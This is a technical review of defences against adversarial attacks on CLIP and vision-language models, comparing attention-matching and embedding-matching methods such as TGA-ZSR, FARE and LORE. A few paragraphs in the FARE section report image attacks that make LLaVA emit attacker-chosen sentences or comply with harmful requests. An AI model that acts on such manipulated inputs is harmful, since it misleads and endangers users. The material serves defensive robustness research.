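A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. If $a_c(u)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $u$, the simplest map adds up the squared activations:

$$Q(u) = \sum_c a_c(u)^2 .$$

This map needs no label and is bright wherever the network responds strongly, whatever it is responding to. Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a map for a specific class. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, sums the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero.

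In CLIP, a text can take the place of the class. The vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector $\mathbf{v}_\theta(x)_u$ for each patch $u$. The text-guided map is the inner product of these vectors with the embedding of a text $t$:

$$A_\theta(x,t)_u = \mathbf{v}_\theta(x)_u^\top\, \mathbf{s}(t).$$

The CLIP model in the experiments below splits an image into 49 patches, so the map starts as a 7-by-7 grid. The last steps enlarge the map to the size of the image and scale its values to between 0 and 1. The result shows which parts of the image match the text most strongly, but not how strong the match is overall.

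### The matching loss and what it leaves free

Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a normalised difference between maps. With $Q_j(x)$ for the map at layer $j$, written out as one long vector, and $x'$ for the attacked image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AT}} = \sum_j \left\| \frac{Q_j(x')}{\|Q_j(x')\|_2} - \frac{Q_j(x)}{\|Q_j(x)\|_2} \right\|_2 .$$

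Because of the division, a network cannot lower the loss just by shrinking all its activations.

Suppose a network has one channel that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, and uses each channel's average over four positions as the logit for that class. If an attack swaps the two channels, the two logits swap as well, but this loss stays at zero.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Logit |
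|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat channel, clean | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dog channel, clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Map, clean** | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cat channel, attacked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dog channel, attacked | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Map, attacked** | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The prediction changes from cat to dog, but the map is identical. The map gives only the total strength of the response at each position, while the classifier depends on how that strength is divided among the channels. In ResNet-101, a large, standard convolutional network, the last block has 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, so the map replaces about 100,000 numbers with 49.

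A text-guided map would usually change under this swap, because the text embedding weights the two channels differently, but it does not reflect every change. If an attack raises a patch's match with "dog" from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves its match with "cat" at 0.3, the map for "cat" stays the same. CLIP's vision transformers also take the image embedding from a separate vector, the class token, rather than from an average of the patches, so keeping the patches' match with a text steady does not guarantee that the image embedding's match stays steady.

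### Early methods for image classifiers

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, measured how attacks shift a network's attention before designing a defence based on that shift. They took 38,245 ImageNet images that a network classified correctly and attacked each with one gradient step towards the least likely class. The attack succeeded on 74.1% of them. For each image, they compared the five brightest cells of an 8-by-8 Grad-CAM map before and after the attack. The overlap (the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.393 where the attack succeeded and 0.574 where it failed.

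A larger shift is therefore associated with a changed prediction. The shift may not cause the change, since the same altered features produce both the map and the prediction. But there is some evidence that the shift itself matters. When Wu and colleagues added it to the loss of an iterative attack, accuracy on these images fell from 13.6% to 10.8%.

Their defence adds two losses to the classification loss. Attention rectification blanks out the region that the map highlights and trains the network to make its prediction for the masked image as different as possible from its prediction for the unmasked one. If the map had missed part of the evidence, the prediction would change little after masking and the loss would be high. Attention preservation penalises the distance between the maps of the clean and attacked images.

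The results depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the one-step attack kept 76.59% accuracy under that attack but only 0.36% under 20 steps of PGD, even though PGD had a smaller budget (0.1 of the pixel range, against 0.15). On MNIST, a version trained with PGD kept 90.09% accuracy under 100 steps, compared with 88.37% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The ImageNet tests used one-step attacks and a three-round version, but not PGD. The model kept 34.11% accuracy under the three-round attack, which is weak evidence of robustness given how far accuracy fell under PGD on CIFAR-10.

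Goodman and colleagues added the map loss and logit pairing to adversarial training. They attacked with up to 200 steps of PGD at very large budgets, but never gave the attacker the weights of the defended model. Their "gray-box" attacker knows the original network and the defence algorithm, and their black-box attacker uses a different network. The table gives accuracy in percent under the gray-box attack.

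| Method | 17 flower classes, 64/256 | 17 flower classes, 128/256 | Four ImageNet classes, 64/256 | Dogs and cats, 64/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55 | 34 | 76 | 51 |
| Logit pairing | 47 | 23 | 54 | 57 |
| Attention matching | 41 | 24 | 76 | 50 |
| Both | 68 | 50 | 82 | 67 |

Attention matching alone never beat plain adversarial training, but combining the two beat everything else. The absolute figures mean little, because a budget of 128/256 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier can give that grey image only one label. With 17 equally common classes, no model can exceed about 6% accuracy under the best possible attack. The reported 50% therefore measures how poorly the attacks transferred to a model whose weights the attacker didn't have.

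Goodman and colleagues also measured activation in the regions that distinguish one flower from another. Under the gray-box attack at 64/256, it was 0.56 with attention matching and 0.44 with plain adversarial training. The second model was still 14 points more accurate, so higher activation in these regions does not guarantee higher accuracy.

### TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, brought the idea to CLIP. In their examples, an attack moved the bright region of the text-guided map onto another object or the background, or made it disappear. Their method, TGA-ZSR, fine-tunes CLIP on Tiny ImageNet in these steps:

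1. A two-step PGD attack at 1/255 changes the image to raise the label loss.
2. The model in training computes text-guided maps for the attacked and the clean image, using only the text of the true class.
3. The frozen reference model computes the map for the clean image.
4. Training minimises the label loss plus the distances of the first two maps from the third.

Leaving out the text $t$ and the average over images, the loss is

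$$L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \left\| A_\theta(x') - A_0(x) \right\|_2 + \beta \left\| A_\theta(x) - A_0(x) \right\|_2 .$$

The $\alpha$ term, the refinement module, is meant to undo the shift that an attack causes. The $\beta$ term, the constraint module, is meant to preserve CLIP's behaviour on clean images. As in logit pairing, the training attack maximises only the label loss, so it does not search for the changes that would most disturb the attention map.

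The follow-up, *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026), measures the shift on three sets of ImageNet images with outlined objects. The overlap between original CLIP's map and the object was between 0.291 and 0.310 on clean images, and an attack lowered it by only 0.007 to 0.011. Overlap captures only part of the shift, because a map can change without changing its overlap with the object. Still, the drop is small for attacks that can remove nearly all of CLIP's accuracy, and the striking examples may not be typical.

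The 2026 paper also found that the map sometimes highlights irrelevant regions on clean images, which makes it a poor target. Its new method, Comp-TGA, adds a second map for a non-class prompt, "This is not a photo of a [class]", which is supposed to pick out the background. It then multiplies the first map by the inverse of the second, patch by patch:

$$A_{\text{comp}} = A \odot (1 - A_{\text{non}}).$$

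The combined map multiplies each patch's value in the class map by one minus its value in the non-class map. A patch with values of 0.8 and 0.3 therefore gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.06. The combined map overlaps better with the objects, at 0.351 to 0.366 for original CLIP. That overlap changed by less than 0.001 under attack, so by this measure the refinement module has little shift to correct.

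The wording of the second prompt matters less than one would expect from the method's rationale. The class prompt alone gave 41.45% robust accuracy. Adding "This is the background of the photo" raised it to 43.24%, while adding the non-class prompt instead raised it to 44.46%.

Two other methods extend attention matching to text. *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defends against attacks on both the text and the image. It aligns a text-guided map of the image and an image-guided map of the text, and merges self-attention from shallow and deep layers into one spatial map. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* reports that changing only the image shifts the maps for both image and text, and uses this finding to guide prompt tuning from a few examples.

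### Reported gains and ablations

The table gives accuracy in percent from Yu and colleagues' 2026 paper, averaged over Tiny ImageNet and 15 other datasets. All attacks have a budget of 1/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | 43.36 | 28.83 | 28.43 | 28.28 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60 | 32.51 | 31.07 | 30.78 |
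| TGA-ZSR | 56.44 | 42.09 | 41.24 | 30.77 |
| Comp-TGA | 55.44 | 44.46 | 44.42 | 31.41 |

Under PGD, TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 9.6 points and Comp-TGA leads it by 12. Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR's lead disappears and Comp-TGA's shrinks to 0.6 points. The AutoAttack results also come from different models, because Yu and colleagues used smaller values of $\beta$ for that test. Those models had clean accuracies of 50.42% (TGA-ZSR) and 48.94% (Comp-TGA).

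TGA-ZSR's advantage also depends on the training data. When it was fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes instead of Tiny ImageNet, it beat PMG-AFT under PGD by only 0.8 points.

The 2026 paper also varied the weights of the two map terms. The figures below are again mean accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD.

| $\alpha$ (attacked image) | $\beta$ (clean image) | TGA-ZSR, robust | TGA-ZSR, clean | Comp-TGA, robust | Comp-TGA, clean |
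|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.45 | 44.97 | 29.45 | 44.97 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 31.44 | 50.42 | 30.36 | 46.16 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 26.72 | 58.98 | 42.69 | 55.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 31.10 | 56.26 | 44.46 | 55.44 |

The method is based on the idea that a defence should keep the attention map steady under attack, but the term that does this adds only one or two points by itself. In Comp-TGA, the term that uses only clean images accounts for 13 of the 15 points gained. In TGA-ZSR, the corresponding term at the same weight lowers robust accuracy by almost three points. TGA-ZSR reaches 42% only in a narrow range of weights. At $\beta = 0.05$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.09 lowers that figure by about ten points.

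It is unclear why matching maps on clean images should protect a model so well against attacks. The matching term may make PGD less effective without making the model equally robust. The AutoAttack results fit this explanation, but the Carlini–Wagner results count against it. An adaptive attack that maximised both the map distance and a margin between classes also counts against it, since it lowered Comp-TGA's accuracy only to 42.40%. However, under PGD at 2/255, twice the training budget, Comp-TGA's accuracy was 15.20%, compared with 19.64% for PMG-AFT.

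Yu and colleagues take two other ablations in the 2024 paper as support for their design choices, but the evidence is limited. Replacing the text-guided maps with Grad-CAM maps gave 29.47% robust accuracy, and replacing the straight-line distance with cosine or $\ell_1$ distance gave about 29.55%. These figures are almost the same as the 29.45% from the label loss alone, and clean accuracy barely changed either. The replacement terms may have been too small to affect training, in which case a different weight could have changed the result.

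### Attention as one term among several

The channel swap shows that matching maps cannot be enough by itself, but every method here also has a label loss, which would penalise the swap. The map term could still help by ruling out other changes. For CLIP, the AutoAttack results are the best test of this. TGA-ZSR gains 2.5 points of robust accuracy and 7.1 points of clean accuracy over adversarial fine-tuning on CLIP's own loss, and Comp-TGA gains 3.1 and 5.6. PMG-AFT, which matches probabilities, gains about as much robust accuracy but only 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Attention matching therefore seems to help, mostly by preserving clean accuracy.

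Cui and colleagues measured the squared distance between each fine-tuned model's embedding of an attacked image and original CLIP's embedding of the clean one. TGA-ZSR had the largest distance of the ten methods they compared, 0.695, so it does not work by keeping the embedding in place. TeCoA, which has no term for preserving CLIP's representations, had a distance of 0.476. In their tests at 2/255, TGA-ZSR was three points more robust than TeCoA but almost three points less robust than PMG-AFT. Distance alone does not determine robustness, since AGFT had a distance nearly as large as TGA-ZSR's, 0.613, and was more robust than all three.

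## Matching embeddings

Attention matching leaves CLIP's image embedding largely free to move. Embedding matching penalises that movement directly, and it needs neither labels nor candidate texts.

### FARE

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), in *Robust CLIP*. They criticised TeCoA for its narrow focus on the training classes and for its reliance on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. TeCoA could change the length of each image's embedding by a different factor without changing its loss. This would not harm zero-shot classification, but it could affect larger models that take CLIP's output as input, because they use the vectors without normalising their length.

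FARE therefore works with the embeddings before anything rescales them. With $\phi_\theta$ for the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ for the frozen original, its loss for an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi_\theta(x') - \phi_0(x) \right\|_2^2 .$$

In each training step, the frozen encoder first computes the embedding of the clean image, which serves as the target. Ten steps of PGD then search for the change to the image that moves the new encoder's embedding as far as possible from the target, and the weight update moves the embedding back toward it. Because the target comes from the image itself, any collection of images would work. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet without its labels to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. Two passes through the data took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

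The same term also constrains the embeddings of clean images. An unchanged image is always within the attacker's budget, so the distance between its embedding and the target cannot exceed the maximum in the formula. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would reproduce the original embedding of every training image, attacked or not.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 13 zero-shot datasets for a large CLIP model, under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack.

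| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA. Its robustness is similar or slightly better, except when the attack has twice the training budget. TeCoA does much better on ImageNet itself, where it trained with the labels. Among models trained at 4/255, TeCoA reaches 44.3% accuracy under attacks of that size, against 33.3% for FARE.

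Probability matching can give more robustness than embedding matching. On a smaller CLIP model at 2/255, Cui and colleagues measured 57.09% clean and 29.34% robust accuracy for FARE, 54.08% and 31.99% for PMG-AFT, and 56.35% and 33.60% for AGFT. At 4/255, AGFT beat FARE on both measures. Embedding matching preserves clean accuracy well, but it is not the most robust method for classification among those that use a frozen CLIP.

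### Replacing the encoder inside a larger model

The case for FARE is stronger in systems such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, in which a language model describes images or answers questions about them. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the image into vectors, and a learned connector passes these to the language model. If a robust encoder produces nearly the same vectors as the original, its weights can replace the original weights. Schlarmann and colleagues made this swap without retraining the connector or the language model.

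The loss does not guarantee that the swap will work, because FARE matches only the class token, while LLaVA also uses the vectors for individual patches, taken from the second-to-last layer. The compatibility of these patch vectors is therefore an empirical finding. Matching all the vectors during training took more memory and brought no improvement.

To test the combined systems, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 images per dataset with 100 steps of APGD, using several correct captions or answers as labels. Where these attacks failed, they attacked the images again at higher numerical precision. The table shows results for LLaVA, with accuracy in percent for answers and CIDEr scores for captions. CIDEr measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

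| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

On clean images, FARE loses at most about half as much performance as TeCoA, as its design should ensure. Its lead is smaller under attack and disappears for question answering at the larger perturbation budget used in training.

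In a second test, an attack ran for 10,000 steps to make LLaVA produce one of six sentences chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks. It succeeded on every image with the original CLIP and on none with either encoder trained at 4/255. Resisting this targeted attack is easier than describing an attacked image well, and the same FARE encoder lost 60% of its caption score under the untargeted attack.

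Schlarmann and colleagues also tried a jailbreak attack, which alters an image to make the model comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original CLIP and 15 with FARE, close to the 13 it complied with when the image was unaltered. At 64/255, it complied with 23 with FARE. They call this evaluation preliminary because better attacks might do more damage.

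### Sim-CLIP: cosine similarity instead of distance

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity. With $R$ and $R'$ for the embeddings of the clean and the attacked image, their loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R', \operatorname{sg}(R)\big) + \cos\big(R, \operatorname{sg}(R')\big)\Big].$$

The stop-gradient operation $\operatorname{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant when the weight update is computed. Both embeddings come from the encoder being trained, so the formula contains no frozen reference model. This creates a risk of collapse, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a perfect score. Hossain and Imteaj added the stop-gradient to prevent this.

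As written, the formula cannot keep Sim-CLIP near the original model. The first term sends a gradient through $R'$ and the second through $R$, and their sum is exactly half the ordinary gradient of the cosine similarity, so the update is smaller but has the same direction. Sim-CLIP more likely stays near the original because its training is short, with only two passes at a low learning rate.

Their case against the squared distance is also weak. They argue that distances in high-dimensional spaces become nearly uniform and that the squared distance favours pixel-level similarity. But FARE compares embeddings, not pixels, and for vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

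$$\|u-v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v).$$

The new loss differs from FARE's only in having no reference model and ignoring the length of the embeddings. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried the sum of absolute differences in FARE's loss instead, mean zero-shot robust accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 33.7% to 33.9%.

Hossain and Imteaj nevertheless reported better results. With LLaVA and encoders trained at 4/255, Sim-CLIP's caption score under attack at 4/255 was 90.3, compared with 83.5 for FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE on the same dataset and budget, which suggests that Hossain and Imteaj's attack was much weaker. Hossain and Imteaj also describe their training attack as maximising cross-entropy with the true label, but state that training discards the labels.

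Sim-CLIP's reported advantage depends on the test. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained both methods from their official code at a higher image resolution. On captions at 4/255, FARE now scored 67.2 and Sim-CLIP 60.7. Under a stronger attack at 8/255, FARE averaged 13.0 over two captioning datasets and Sim-CLIP 11.2. Sim-CLIP did better on two of the four question-answering datasets, but FARE had the higher average across all four.

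### LORE: a limit on clean drift

FARE uses a single distance for both clean and attacked images. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that this hurt clean accuracy at large budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255, where it fell sharply early in training and training became unstable. *LORE* also tested adding the clean distance to the loss with a fixed weight, but robustness then came with a large drop in clean accuracy.

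LORE turns the clean distance into a constraint. It minimises FARE's loss subject to

$$\left\| \phi_\theta(x) - \phi_0(x) \right\|_2^2 \le \rho \left\| \phi_0(x) \right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\rho$ sets how far a clean embedding may move relative to its original length. To enforce the limit, a small second network reads the frozen embedding of each image and outputs a weight $\lambda(x) \ge 0$. Training then alternates between two updates. The encoder reduces the attacked distance plus $\lambda(x)$ times the amount by which the clean distance exceeds its limit. After one or more such steps, the second network raises $\lambda(x)$ for images that violate the limit and lowers it for those with room to spare. Images that are hard to keep in place thus get more weight.

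Khodabandeh and colleagues tested LORE on the same 13 zero-shot datasets with a smaller CLIP model. The figures are mean accuracies in percent under the two APGD attacks.

| Training budget | Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | FARE | 60.0 | 35.6 | 1.8 |
| 1/255 | LORE | 60.5 | 38.7 | 3.0 |
| 2/255 | FARE | 54.1 | 39.4 | 9.4 |
| 2/255 | LORE | 57.0 | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| 4/255 | FARE | 44.7 | 37.2 | 18.2 |
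| 4/255 | LORE | 50.2 | 42.2 | 22.5 |

LORE's gains in clean accuracy over FARE grow with the perturbation budget used in training, which fits the explanation that FARE loses clean accuracy to instability. LORE also worked for DINOv2, an image encoder with no text encoder. For a small version trained at 8/255, LORE reached 75.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 13.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 55.1% and 8.1% for FARE.

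LORE's gain in robustness is surprising at first, because it minimises the same attacked distance as FARE over a smaller set of encoders, so the lowest value it can reach is no lower than FARE's. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove this and conclude that the constraint steers training away from poor local minima. If so, the advantage would come from the optimisation rather than the objective. LORE can also take several encoder steps for each batch of attacked images, which gives it more updates in the same number of passes.

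The constraint guarantees that the cosine similarity between a clean image and any text changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, a value used in the paper, the limit is 0.63. CLIP's candidate texts often differ in similarity by only a few hundredths, so the guarantee gives almost no information about which text will match the image best. Limiting the change to 0.01 would require $\rho = 0.000025$.

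### QT-AFT: adding captions

FARE's attack moves the embedding as far as it can, in whatever direction is easiest. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* examines where such attacks move embeddings by attacking 10,000 ImageNet images in several ways and measuring each attacked image's cosine similarity to the clean image, the text of the true class and a detailed caption.

| Image | To clean image | To class text | To caption |
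|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA's attack | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE's attack | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| QT-AFT's attack | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

FARE's attack moves the embedding much further from the clean image's embedding than TeCoA's attack does, but leaves it closer to the text embedding of the correct class. A larger shift in the embedding is therefore not necessarily more harmful to a classifier.

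QT-AFT, the paper's proposed method, adds a contrastive loss to FARE's distance. This loss is like the one used to pre-train CLIP and is computed on detailed captions. The training attack maximises both terms jointly. A vision-language model generated the captions in advance, at about 50 words each. Unlike class names, they describe colours, backgrounds and other objects.

On a medium-sized CLIP model, under AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT had a mean robust accuracy of 25.8% over 16 zero-shot datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE. Clean accuracy was 51.6% for QT-AFT and 50.3% for FARE. Using class names instead of captions gave 23.3% robust accuracy, so most of the gain came from the richer text. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points, and shuffling the words lowered it by 1.8. On a dataset of textures, where the class names are mostly adjectives,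 removing the nouns from the captions raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. These figures come from at most 1,000 images per dataset, so small differences may be noise.

The gain did not appear on every model. On the large CLIP model, QT-AFT had a higher clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% against 54.5%) but a slightly lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%). One dataset of microscope images of tissue accounts for the deficit. FARE scored 48.0% on this two-class dataset both with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave every image the same answer. Without that dataset, QT-AFT would lead by 0.8 points. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues at 2/255, adding captions to FARE raised robust accuracy by half a point and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

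*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also combines matching with text supervision. It builds on one network trained with TeCoA's loss and another trained with FARE's, because TeCoA's loss uses text features and FARE's uses image features.

### Does staying in CLIP's space limit robustness?

All these methods assume that a robust encoder should stay close to CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue that this assumption limits how robust the encoder can become. Robust features may need a different arrangement from CLIP's, and a loss that ties the encoder to CLIP's embeddings prevents that arrangement. They propose to start from an encoder that is already robust and train the larger model to use it.

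This requires a way to choose the encoder before paying for the full training. Their alignment test takes a robust encoder $\phi_r$ and learns one matrix $W$ that maps its features into CLIP's space, by minimising

$$1 - \cos\big(\phi_0(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

over a set of images. The mapped features then serve as image embeddings for zero-shot classification with CLIP's texts, under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. An encoder does well if it is robust and a linear map can recover CLIP's meanings from its features. The test is more lenient than FARE's loss. If an encoder produced CLIP's embeddings rotated by 90 degrees, $W$ could undo the rotation completely, whereas FARE would penalise it heavily.

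The AdvXL encoders did best. They were adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of image-text pairs, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. Malik and colleagues then built LLaVA models around several encoders, including AdvXLCLIP, a variant without the ImageNet stage. The table gives average caption scores on two datasets. The attack at 8/255 uses several correct captions and a second round at higher precision.

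| Vision encoder | Data for adversarial training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | ImageNet, no labels | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-G | web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is about as large as the CLIP encoder behind FARE, so model size does not explain its lead. In question answering under the same attack, its accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 14.2% for FARE. Further adversarial training of the language model and the part connecting it to the encoder raised the scores under attack to 43.5 for captions and 30.2% for answers. The same training failed with the original CLIP encoder, as the caption score fell to 54.8 on clean images and to zero under attack. Updating the robust encoder during this stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5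 to 35.1.

These results show that much more robustness is possible than FARE achieves, but not that closeness to CLIP limits FARE's robustness, because AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training on far more varied data. The ViT-B/16 encoder is the closest to a control. It was trained on ImageNet without a tie to CLIP and did worse than FARE, although it is also smaller and was never trained on text. A decisive experiment would give two encoders the same web-scale adversarial training and train only one to match CLIP's embeddings.

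Embedding matching also has the practical advantage of keeping the encoder compatible with existing models, and Malik and colleagues concede part of this when they call the constraint "practical". One FARE encoder can go into LLaVA, OpenFlamingo or a zero-shot classifier unchanged, whereas an encoder with its own space needs a newly trained connecting part, and usually a retuned language model, for each system. Other components can stay in use as well. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) made CLIP's text encoder robust in a separate step and kept the vision performance of the robust image encoders paired with it. Compatibility matters little to someone who can retrain the whole system, and the results of Malik and colleagues favour an encoder with its own space.

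### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose the frozen CLIP assigns a clean image $x$ to text $t_y$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the frozen encoder's embedding of $x$, both scaled to length one. The lead of $t_y$ over another text $t_j$ then changes by $(\mathbf{s}(t_y)-\mathbf{s}(t_j))^\top \Delta$. This cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the decision stays the same if

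$$\|\Delta\|_2 < \min_{j \neq y} \frac{\cos_0(x,t_y) - \cos_0(x,t_j)}{\|\mathbf{s}(t_y)-\mathbf{s}(t_j)\|_2}.$$

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this condition for any linear classifier on top of an encoder. They measured the shift within a single encoder, but the same argument applies when the shift is measured from a frozen reference.

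If an image's two best texts have similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 with the image and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, the text embeddings are 0.447 apart. The image embedding must then shift by at least 0.03/0.447 = 0.067 before the second text can overtake the first. A lower-ranked text can sometimes overtake the best one after a smaller shift. A third text with a similarity of 0.24 to the image and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the best text would need a shift of 0.045, because moving towards it closes the gap between the two scores faster.

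Actual shifts are far larger. The squared distance of 0.476 that Cui and colleagues report for TeCoA corresponds to a shift of 0.69, about ten times the first limit. TeCoA still classified about a quarter of the images attacked at 2/255 correctly, so a shift beyond the limit does not always change the decision. Nern and colleagues also found that every image that met the condition was robust, but so were some that did not. When they moved a robust ImageNet encoder to CIFAR-10, almost no image met the condition.

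Outside the limit, whether a shift changes the answer depends on its direction. In the example, a shift of 0.07 along the difference between the two text embeddings would change the answer, while a much longer one at right angles to it would not change their ranking. The squared distance penalises shifts of the same length equally, whatever their direction.

Even within the limit, the guarantee only preserves the frozen CLIP's decision, including any mistakes. Establishing it also requires knowing the largest shift that any allowed attack could cause, and PGD finds only a lower bound on that. LLaVA has no fixed list of texts from which to calculate a margin. Its language model takes in patch vectors that FARE's loss does not include and processes them through many nonlinear layers, so only attacks on the complete system can show whether the embedding distance is small enough.

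## How semantic drift arises

Embedding matching penalises the distance between the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean one. That distance arises both because the attacker has changed the image and because fine-tuning has changed the encoder.

### The two parts of drift

Let $\mathbf{r}_\theta$ be the new encoder's embedding and $\mathbf{r}_0$ the frozen encoder's, both scaled to length one. The total drift of an image $x$ with attacked version $x'$ is

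$$\Delta = \mathbf{r}_\theta(x') - \mathbf{r}_0(x) = \underbrace{\mathbf{r}_\theta(x') - \mathbf{r}_\theta(x)}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{r}_\theta(x) - \mathbf{r}_0(x)}_{\text{fine-tuning}} .$$

The second part, which comes from fine-tuning, is zero in undefended CLIP but present in a fine-tuned model even without an attack. TRADES acts on the attack part because it compares a model's attacked and clean predictions. LORE's constraint limits the fine-tuning part, while FARE and AGFT penalise the total.

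The fine-tuning part can be large. On 15 datasets that the models had not trained on, Cui and colleagues found that TeCoA's mean squared distance from original CLIP was 0.444 on clean images and 0.476 under attack. The difference of 0.032 is not the size of the attack part, because squared lengths add up only when two vectors are at right angles, and the measurements do not include the angle.

Authors use "drift" for either part, and sometimes for something else. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) uses it for the movement of a fine-tuned model's attention maps away from the pre-trained ones. *ATAC* (2025), which presents a test-time defence, uses it for the movement of an image's embedding when the defence makes altered copies of the image. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026)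 uses "semantic drift" for changes in how well an image matches texts under small transformations, without any fine-tuning. A figure for drift is therefore hard to interpret unless the author states which two representations it compares.

### How attacks move an embedding

CLIP's image embeddings shift even when an attack targets a different model. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to embed images altered to fool ordinary classifiers. The distance between the average clean embedding and the average attacked one grew with the perturbation budget.

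The shift also had a typical direction. A detector that measured only how close an image lay to the shift's expected end point scored 0.94 for a one-step attack and 0.89 for PGD, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.66 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, so not all attacks push embeddings in the same direction. Texts such as "An image with noise" also helped to separate attacked images from clean ones, so some of the shift probably reflects the added pattern itself rather than a change in what the image seems to show.

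An attack on CLIP itself can move an embedding in the most damaging direction. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested how stable embeddings are after such an attack. They added random noise to clean images and to images attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, then measured how far each embedding moved. Under weak noise, attacked embeddings moved slightly less than clean ones, an effect that earlier work had named false stability. Under stronger noise, they moved much further than clean ones. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, changes to colour and geometry, and attacks at 1/255 and 8/255.

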